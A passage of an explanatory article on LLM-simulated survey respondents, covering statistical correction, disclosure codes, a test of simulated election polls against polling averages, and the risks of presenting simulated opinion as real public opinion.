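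He tried the last of these, splitting the sample, on his own data. In the study of 85 people, the version chosen on one half came within 0.003 of the human correlation in that half but was off by 0.381 in the other. With 500 people, the chosen version scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. Splitting the sample shows when a version did well by luck, but the builder needs data from hundreds of people to choose a good one.

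Rectification also limits the damage from a bad configuration. If the builder chooses the configuration before looking at the human answers, a bad choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This protection weakens if the builder tries 66 configurations, rectifies each estimate, and publishes the most convenient one.

### What to disclose

The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of AAPOR, the main American association of opinion researchers, now requires any study of public opinion that includes simulated respondents to identify them as AI-generated, and it does not count them as "participants". The code also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) adds that researchers should explain how they created an artificial sample, give the number of human responses behind each estimate, and acknowledge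 limitations that AI tools introduce. An AAPOR task force also produced a disclosure tool in *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026).

The market-research industry has a similar rule. Esomar and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) revised their joint code in 2025. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, anyone who publishes research must tell the public about any use of AI or synthetic data and how far humans oversaw the work. The ICC says the code covers the clients who commission research as well as the companies that carry it out.

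This also affects the 400 residents, because the city feeds their details to a model. The Insights Association, an American trade body, advises researchers in its *Code in Action* to tell participants in clear language if their data may go into a simulation.

A label tells readers that the answers are simulated but gives them no way to judge the simulation. For that, they need:

- the exact version of the model and the dates on which it ran;
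- the full prompt, the rules that turned data into personas, and the settings;
- every configuration that the team tried, and how it chose one;
- the number of real people behind each figure, and how the team recruited them;
- the human, simulated and corrected estimates side by side, with the weight given to the simulation.

If the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.6, the city could report that 51% of 400 randomly chosen residents supported the charge, that a simulation of 10,000 residents put support at 62%, and that combining the two gave an estimate of 52%, with a margin of error of 4 points. It should not describe the combined data as a sample of 10,400 residents.

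### Which uses have defenders

The least ambitious uses of simulation have the most support. Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can already use simulations, cautiously, for pilot studies and other exploratory work, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. They name five obstacles to wider use: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy (the model's tendency to please its user), alienness (answers that look human but are produced in nonhuman ways) and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They think all five can be solved and that wider use may be possible soon.

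The evidence supports some uses of simulated pilots better than others. Using a model to find confusing questions is low-risk, because after a false alarm researchers only have to check the question again. A Stanford University article (2025) featuring Anthis also mentions estimating the best sample size, which is much riskier. In the examples described earlier, researchers who relied on simulations for this would have recruited at most a tenth of the people they needed.

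Using simulations to decide which ideas to test on people is more promising, provided that the researcher doesn't rely on statistical significance. Hullman and colleagues note that in Cui, Li and Zhou's replications, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 leaflets work, and the simulation flags as significant 80% of both the effective and the ineffective leaflets. It flags 80 leaflets, of which 8 work, so a flagged leaflet is no more likely to work than one picked at random. Ranking the leaflets by predicted effect can still help. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings next to the final human results, so that others can learn how useful such rankings are.

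For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues favour methods such as rectification over showing that simulated answers resemble human ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, by van Loon and Kanopka, likewise treats predictions as additional measurements within an experiment on people.

Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), would let political parties use simulated focus groups to help them decide what to do, but not to learn how voters make sense of politics. He thinks even that use should depend on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. He accepts using the simulations for brainstorming within the party, but not for choosing whether to enter an alliance.

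The main advocates of replacing human respondents are companies that sell synthetic respondents. Cummins names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics as firms that market them as a supplement to or substitute for people.

The 2026 US Senate elections were a fair test of this idea because the results could not have been in any model's training data. Verasight adjusted a detailed breakdown of the population to match the 2024 election result and Pew's party identification figures, then drew 1,000 personas from it for each of 14 competitive states. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before the elections and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

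| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two main parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The lean accounts for much of the difference. After removing the average lean from each set of forecasts, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. A human sample could have corrected only part of the simulation's lean, because the human polls leaned the same way. If the simulation had leaned only as much as the polls, its typical error would have been about 7.1 points, still larger than the polls'.

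Verasight's simulation was right about the direction of most differences between groups but understated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. It may have avoided the usual exaggeration of group differences because it used the model's probabilities instead of one answer per persona.

Verasight has a commercial interest in human surveys and built the simulation it tested, and another company's simulation might have done better. Fourteen races that shared one national swing are too few to settle how large the gap is. But the test still undercuts any claim that simulated polls can already replace real ones, because elections are among the subjects that models have the most data about.

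### When simulated opinion passes for public opinion

The immediate harm is that people act on a majority that may not exist. If the city announces that 62% of residents support the charge, councillors may stop looking for compromises, and opponents may conclude that they are a small minority when the public is almost evenly split. The false figure is hard to spot because it is plausible. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), Allen Porter points out that such an answer might even be right, but "no voter actually gave it".

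Simulated polls can also distort polling averages and later simulations. Suppose a website averages four human polls of 1,000 people, each showing 51% support, with one simulated poll of 10,000 showing 62%. Weighted by sample size, the average is 59%. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, explains why it decided to leave simulated ones out in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Published simulated results could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then reproduce them and appear to confirm them.

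In August 2026, an organisation admitted that it had made up polls as a "short-term social experiment", after at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared them (AAPOR, 2026). These polls involved no simulation, but an unlabelled simulated poll could spread the same way and would be harder to expose, because its author could produce 10,000 complete sets of answers.

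Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries about a slower effect. She told Karpas that if political leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and repeat it back, they create a shared reality with something artificial at its core. Leaders influence what people talk about and which views seem normal, so a stereotype of a group's opinion could change how others treat the group, and perhaps what its members believe. Nobody has measured how often this happens.
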